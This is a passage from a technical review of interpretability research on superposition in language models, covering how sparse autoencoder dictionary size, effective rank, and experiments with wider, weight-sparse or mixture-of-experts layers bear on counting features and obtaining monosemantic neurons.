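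### Why dictionary size is not a feature count

As a dictionary grows, entries for broad features split into entries for narrower ones, much as neurons can split in larger models. Limiting the dictionary to k active entries at a time encourages this. Suppose a model has 10 features for languages and 20 for subjects, and represents French legal text as the sum of "French" and "law". A dictionary with 30 entries needs two of them for such a text. A dictionary with 200 entries can have one for every combination of language and subject, which frees one of the k active entries for something else. This larger dictionary has almost seven times as many entries as the model has features.

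This could explain the result for the GPT-4 family without any change in superposition. The more features a token activates, the more a fixed k favors dictionary entries that combine features, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. Some entries in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one misses, while others resemble entries already in the smaller one. A second autoencoder trained on a dictionary's directions can also break them down into simpler interpretable parts. So there is no obvious dictionary size to use for counting a model's features.

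The entries of larger dictionaries also seem less reliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether an entry becomes active on new texts similar to those that activated it before. Entries did so less often as dictionaries grew, in all the autoencoder designs tested on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million entries were ever active.

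Reconstruction error can keep falling after the dictionary has found every feature, so it doesn't solve the counting problem. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, and the dictionary may use only one entry at a time. The average error is 5.0% with 8 evenly spaced entries, 1.3% with 16, and 0.3% with 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, although the model still has only one circular feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers how such features, which vary continuously along several dimensions, could distort the scaling of dictionaries.

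If a feature varies along d dimensions instead of one, the error in this kind of example falls roughly as n^(−2/d). At d = 10, the error falls as n^(−0.2), so doubling the dictionary removes only 13% of it. A worse exponent in a larger model could therefore mean that its features vary along more dimensions, rather than that it has more features.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, found evidence for such an effect. They fitted scaling curves to 844 published autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent varied a lot between layers of the same model, even though they all have the same width. In the 9B model, a measure of the curvature of the set of activations accounted for 93% of this variation. They then trained autoencoders on 150 artificial curved surfaces. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly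 determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

Their results also allow a rough comparison of model sizes. In both Gemma models, the exponent peaked about five sixths of the way through the model, at a value within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18 at the same relative depth and k = 50. GPT-4's exponent is slightly better, although the trend in its own family would suggest a worse one. But the Gemma fits leave out the constant error term, which makes their exponents look smaller, and they use a different type of autoencoder. The comparison isn't enough to overturn the result of Gao and colleagues, but it is a reason not to extend that result to other families.

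A dictionary could still be a useful relative measure if separate training runs found the same entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that separate runs may not, because autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features.

### Can features be both superposed and universal?

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that superposition can't be a complete theory of how models represent features if features are also universal. Universal here means that two models trained on the same data to the same performance learn identical features. The argument has four premises:

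1. A model's loss depends on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape.
2. Two models with the same loss and training data have the same features.
3. A model's features are divided evenly among its layers.
4. The number of features per dimension depends only on how rarely the features are active.

Katta compares two models with equally many parameters, one of which is twice as wide and has a quarter as many layers. With invented numbers:

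| | Narrow, deep model | Wide, shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| Model width | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Width² × layers | 25.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Features in total | 1,228,800 | 1,228,800 |
| Features per layer | 51,200 | 204,800 |
| Features per dimension | 50 | 100 |

The wide model packs its features twice as densely, so the fourth premise implies that they should be active less often. But both models process the same text, so the same feature can't be active less often in one than in the other. Katta concludes that either superposition or universality needs revision.

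The first premise is only approximately true, and small differences in loss can come with large differences in features. Under the quantization hypothesis, with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues fitted to Pythia, a model with 1% more avoidable loss has learned about 11% fewer units of knowledge. The formula that Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla also distinguishes these two models, because its width and depth terms add up to about 38% more for the shallow one.

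Equal loss is also weak evidence for the second premise, since two models could reach the same loss by learning different things. Dravid and colleagues found that the share of neurons with a match in an independently trained model falls as models get larger. Features can match even when neurons don't, but this is hard to check with dictionaries if separate training runs on the same model produce different ones.

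The third premise matters most, because changing it can reverse the result. The residual stream carries information forward, so one feature can be present in many layers. If every feature is present in half of the layers, whatever the depth, each layer of either model holds 614,400 features. That is 600 per dimension in the narrow model and 300 in the wide one, so the wide model now has less superposition.

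The fourth premise turns a limit into an equation. Katta takes it from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If each of n features is active with probability p, accurate recovery needs at least

m = C · n · p · ln(1/p)

dimensions, where C is an unspecified constant. For features active on one token in a thousand, and with C = 1, a layer can hold at most 145 features per dimension. Both 50 and 100 are allowed. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, features per dimension fell beyond the critical width, with exactly the same features in the data.

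A network can also exceed such a limit if more error is acceptable. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove upper and lower bounds on the loss of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. These bounds are tight when features are very rare.

Reading the fourth premise as a limit therefore removes the contradiction, even if the other three hold. Katta suggests two other ways to remove it. Features could be spread across several layers, or the number of features in a layer could grow with the square of its width. The second is close to Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features. Doubling the width would then allow almost four times as many features per layer, nearly enough for the wide model in the table.

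The example still shows that two models with the same number of parameters can differ in features per dimension because of their shape alone, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

### How much of a wider MLP layer a model uses

Effective rank measures how many directions account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, and it doesn't require a learned dictionary. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They varied the MLP width from one to eight times the model width while keeping the model width fixed.

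They computed the covariance matrix of the neurons' activations, whose eigenvalues λ_i are the variances along independent directions. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

hard rank = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², soft rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Hard rank and soft rank both equal the number of neurons if the variance is the same in every direction, and both equal 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. Hard rank mostly reflects the strongest directions, while soft rank gives more weight to the many weak ones.

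They fitted each rank as a power of MLP width. The table gives the ranks at the smallest and largest widths, and the fitted exponents with their confidence intervals:

| Model | MLP width | Hard rank | Soft rank | Hard exponent | Soft exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 to 4,096 | 11 to 46 | 112 to 975 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.88 ± 0.49 |
| 130M | 768 to 6,144 | 14 to 53 | 135 to 1,257 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 1.07 ± 0.29 |
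| 250M | 768 to 6,144 | 20 to 80 | 221 to 1,777 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.87 ± 0.35 |

When the MLP layer's width grew eightfold, soft rank grew about as fast, but hard rank only quadrupled. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening an MLP layer mainly adds weak directions, and that the strong ones saturate early.

The evidence for saturation is weak. All three intervals for the hard exponent include 1, which would mean growth in proportion to width, and two of them also include 0. Hard rank is also erratic at intermediate widths. In the 250M model, it was 65 at twice the model width and 23 at six times. The hard exponent is below the soft one in all three models, which favours the paper's conclusion, but the exponents also depend on the model's design. Moving the normalisation step to after each block lowered the soft exponent to 0.71 in the 70M model and 0.82 in the 130M model.

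Even a firmly established low effective rank would be compatible with many rare features, because each contributes little variance. A feature that is active with probability p, and has strength 1 when active, has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all tokens and about 0.00001 for one active on one token in 100,000. About 25,000 of the rare features would together contribute as much variance as the common one.

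For example, suppose ten strong directions each account for 9% of the variance, and many weak ones share the remaining 10% equally:

| | 1,000 weak directions | 10,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rank | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Soft rank | 22 | 28 |

Adding 9,000 weak directions leaves the hard rank unchanged and raises the soft rank by only six. If each of those directions represented a rare feature, both measures would be far below the number of features.

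A high rank is just as uninformative about superposition, because neither rank can exceed the number of neurons. A layer with one equally active feature per neuron has full rank, but so, very nearly, does a layer with a hundred times as many features, all equally rare and pointing in random directions. The growth of weak directions in wider layers is consistent with the extra width going to rarer features, but noise could produce the same pattern.

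In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) avoid the ceiling by applying the soft-rank formula to dictionary entries. They replace p_i with entry i's share of the total activation and call the result the number of effective features. For one MLP layer of Pythia 70M, 21,000 active entries amounted to 5,600 effective features. The count is lower because the formula deliberately gives little weight to rare entries. This makes it a poor measure of those entries, where larger models are most likely to differ from smaller ones.

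Feature splitting also affects this measure. On a small artificial task, the number of effective features kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty for using many entries was weak, but levelled off when the penalty was stronger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. It isn't clear what identical settings would be for models of different sizes, since a dictionary of fixed size has fewer entries per dimension in a wider model.

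*J-space, open models* (Elie, 2026) uses "capacity" to mean the hard rank of a layer's 4,096 directions, each of which makes one common token more likely. This rank was typically 200 to 600. Because the directions cover only common tokens and their number is the same for every model, the rank can't show how many features a layer holds or whether larger models pack them more densely. Elie, who disclaims expertise in the field, set up the experiments, and an AI agent ran them almost autonomously.

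## Experiments that widen a model on purpose

Comparisons between released models rarely isolate the effect of width. Some researchers have instead trained small models, varying the number of neurons or the share of weights in use while holding most other things fixed. These experiments can test whether widening a layer is enough to produce dedicated neurons or whether some pressure towards sparsity is also needed.

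Widening a model alone produces more dedicated neurons, but even a very wide layer can still be polysemantic after training. The largest gains came when researchers also limited how many neurons or weights the model could use.

### Adding neurons to a toy model

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used artificial data with 512 features, of which an average of eight were active per input. A fixed random matrix compressed each list of features into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through one layer of ReLU neurons and had to recover the original list. The experiments varied the number of neurons but kept the input at 64 dimensions, which is like widening an MLP layer without widening the residual stream.

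To score a neuron, they activated each feature on its own and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. This standard is strict enough that a neuron that responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.01 to one other fails, with a score of 0.990.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell with width until there were more neurons than features, then levelled off. The share of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. Beyond that point, the share has to fall unless features take extra neurons. If 512 features take one neuron each, those neurons make up all of a 512-neuron layer but only half of a 1,024-neuron layer. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest layers.

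The number of monosemantic neurons also depended on the learning rate. It varied widely among networks with 1,024 neurons, even though they reached the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that just missed the standard for being monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic even though the layer had twice as many neurons as features. This resembles the way random starting weights can cause features to share neurons by chance.

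Jermyn and colleagues steered training towards the dedicated solution by starting every neuron with a bias of about −1, which keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong. A penalty on activations gave similar results. Both methods encourage sparse activity without adding neurons. The negative bias slightly increased the loss in layers of 256 to 512 neurons and slightly reduced it in wider layers.

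Even the most monosemantic networks had about 65 neurons that responded to most features. Networks with 32 input dimensions had 33 such neurons, and those with 128 had 130. These neurons approximately copy the input to the output, which adjusts the network's confidence in its answers. Their number depends on the size of the input, so adding neurons wouldn't remove them. If MLP layers in language models contain similar neurons, a wider residual stream could increase the number of polysemantic neurons.

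### Why a neuron may stay polysemantic

Jermyn and colleagues trained their models on squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons even in a network without superposition.

Their example has four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together. Each determines the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and it spreads its probability evenly over the tokens it can't tell apart. If the neuron fires only on A, the network is certain when A occurs and otherwise has to choose among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires on A and B, two tokens always remain, and the loss is ln 2. The same example can be worked out for squared error:

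| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A neuron dedicated to one feature and a polysemantic neuron do equally well on squared error, but the polysemantic neuron does better on cross-entropy. Its advantage is much larger when there are many rare features. With 100 of them, a neuron that fires on 50 reduces cross-entropy by 0.69, compared with 0.06 for a neuron dedicated to one.

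Two polysemantic neurons can identify all four features in the example if one fires on A and B and the other on A and C. Adding a third neuron makes it possible to dedicate one neuron each to A, B and C, with none firing on D, but the loss is already at its minimum, so training does not favor the switch. If at most one neuron may fire at a time, the two-neuron arrangement no longer works because both neurons fire on A. Three neurons can still identify every feature, but only if each is dedicated to one feature.

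In this example, then, a model is guaranteed to have dedicated neurons only if it has enough neurons and a limit on how many fire at once. Bricken and colleagues trained real models with such a limit, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition disappeared, but individual neurons still responded to several features. They concluded that changes to architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic.

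That conclusion is too strong, because the example has only one neuron for four features. The example shows that sparsity isn't enough in a narrow layer, but not what happens in a layer with a neuron for every feature. Ordinary text has so many rare features that perhaps no practical layer is that wide.

### Widening a model without adding active weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited connections between neurons. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activations, to a quarter of the values at each point.

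This method can widen a model without adding nonzero weights. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each has half as many connections on average. The wider model can still compute more kinds of function, because the same number of nonzero weights can go in more places.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

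When Gao and colleagues widened a weight-sparse model while keeping the number of layers and nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. Removing weights at a fixed width also made circuits smaller but worsened the predictions. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

A smaller circuit does not necessarily have more neurons dedicated to a single feature. Ten neurons that read from ten entries of the residual stream have 100 connections in a dense model, but only about ten if one weight in ten is nonzero. The circuit would count as ten times smaller even if each neuron responded to just as many features. Gao and colleagues checked some neurons directly and found that several, but not all, had a single meaning across the whole training set. For harder tasks, concepts were still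 spread over groups of neurons that also had other functions. They suggest that layers with millions of neurons instead of thousands might fix this, or that a little superposition may be useful.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found a more serious problem with circuit size. Drori trained two-layer models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, though less clearly on one of three tasks. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model had never learned. For example, a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and other single components) was over 95% accurate at a nonsense task, which was to complete "when rita went to the woods," with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A sensible version of the task, which asks for "she" or "he", took about ten nodes. Some nodes also served a different function in the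 circuit than in the full model. Drori points out that these failures concern the search and are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising.

In a second follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest standard, 9.6% of nonzero weights in a sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart. The figures were 15% for one of OpenAI's sparse models and 0.4% for Pythia 70M. This is better evidence that sparsity itself makes models easier to interpret, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't vary width, and most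 nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models.

The computation this approach requires limits its scale. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because many of their neurons stop activating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

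### Dividing a layer into experts

Mixture-of-experts models can combine width with sparsity using less computation, since only a few experts run on each input. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea by dividing the compressed vector in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. In one comparison, a dense network with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, or about 1.7 per dimension, while three experts with two dimensions each represented 8 in total, or about 1.3 per dimension.

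They also compared networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, arranged as one dense network or as 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts had fewer features per dimension, and so less superposition. But they also had higher loss than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity, because they represented fewer features. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts rose.

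The trend across numbers of experts may partly come from the formula. For experts with m dimensions each, of which k run on each input, Chaudhari and colleagues calculate

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W^e‖² / m

where ‖W^e‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of expert e's feature directions, so that a fully represented feature counts as about one. They define p_e both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to k, but the weights add up to one. If they used the weights, dividing by k would make a network with five active experts look five times less crowded than it is. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts used one, two and five at a time, so such an error would produce a fall like the one they report. It wouldn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four experts, where k is 1.

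That experiment divided a layer without widening it, because the total number of dimensions stayed the same. In a separate test, Chaudhari and colleagues added experts of a fixed size and always ran only one. Superposition mostly decreased and the average loss fell, as one would hope with extra width, but these networks had only two or three features. None of the networks had neurons in the compressed vector, so the paper calls a feature "monosemantic" if it overlaps little with others, whether or not it lies along a single axis.

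*The Expert Strikes Back* compared two real language models and found that single neurons predicted features better in OLMoE than in the dense OLMo 7B. OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Because the two models have about the same total size, size can't easily explain the advantage, but the way OLMoE's router sorts tokens among experts could.

### Varying width and activation sparsity separately

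Two experiments with small transformers compare the effects of width and activation sparsity more directly. For *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models on records of chess games. They found the neuron that best predicted each of many board properties, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores. Widening the MLP layers from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons, while keeping model width and depth fixed, raised the average. Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised it further, especially in larger models, although the strictest limit wasn't always best. As with the Pythia probes, a wider layer offers more candidates for the best neuron, so more specialised neurons may not account for the whole gain from width.

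The *Sparse Transformer* experiments avoid this problem because they score randomly chosen neurons. The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, with seven MLP widths and five settings for how many neurons could be active. All had the same model width, data and random seed. As before, the score is the accuracy of predictions made from a description of each neuron:

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy | 95% interval |
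|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 56.5% | 51–61% |
| 1,024 | None | 60.5% | 55–65% |
| 8,192 | None | 66.7% | 61–72% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% | 82–91% |

Making the layer 32 times as wide raised accuracy by about 10 points. Limiting the widest of these layers to eight active neurons added another 20 points. Width alone seems to help, but most of the improvement came only with the limit. The table doesn't include a narrow layer with the same limit, so it doesn't show how much the limit would help without the extra width.

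The researchers then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192 neurons. Each sparse-layer neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of those 20 mixed about 150 sparse-layer neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer combined sparse-layer neurons for body parts, time expressions and two unrelated grammatical patterns. Superposition predicts this mixing when a layer becomes too narrow, but the smaller layer also lacked the sparse layer's limit on activity, so its width may not be the only cause.

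A sparse model needs a wider layer to predict text as well as an ordinary one. The sparse model with 8,192 neurons did only about as well as the ordinary one with 1,024. According to a formula fitted to all 35 models, tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. At 16,384 neurons with eight active, 23% of neurons were dead even though the researchers regularly reset inactive ones during training. Children's stories contain far fewer rare names and facts than ordinary text, so a general language model might need much wider layers to get neurons this specialised.
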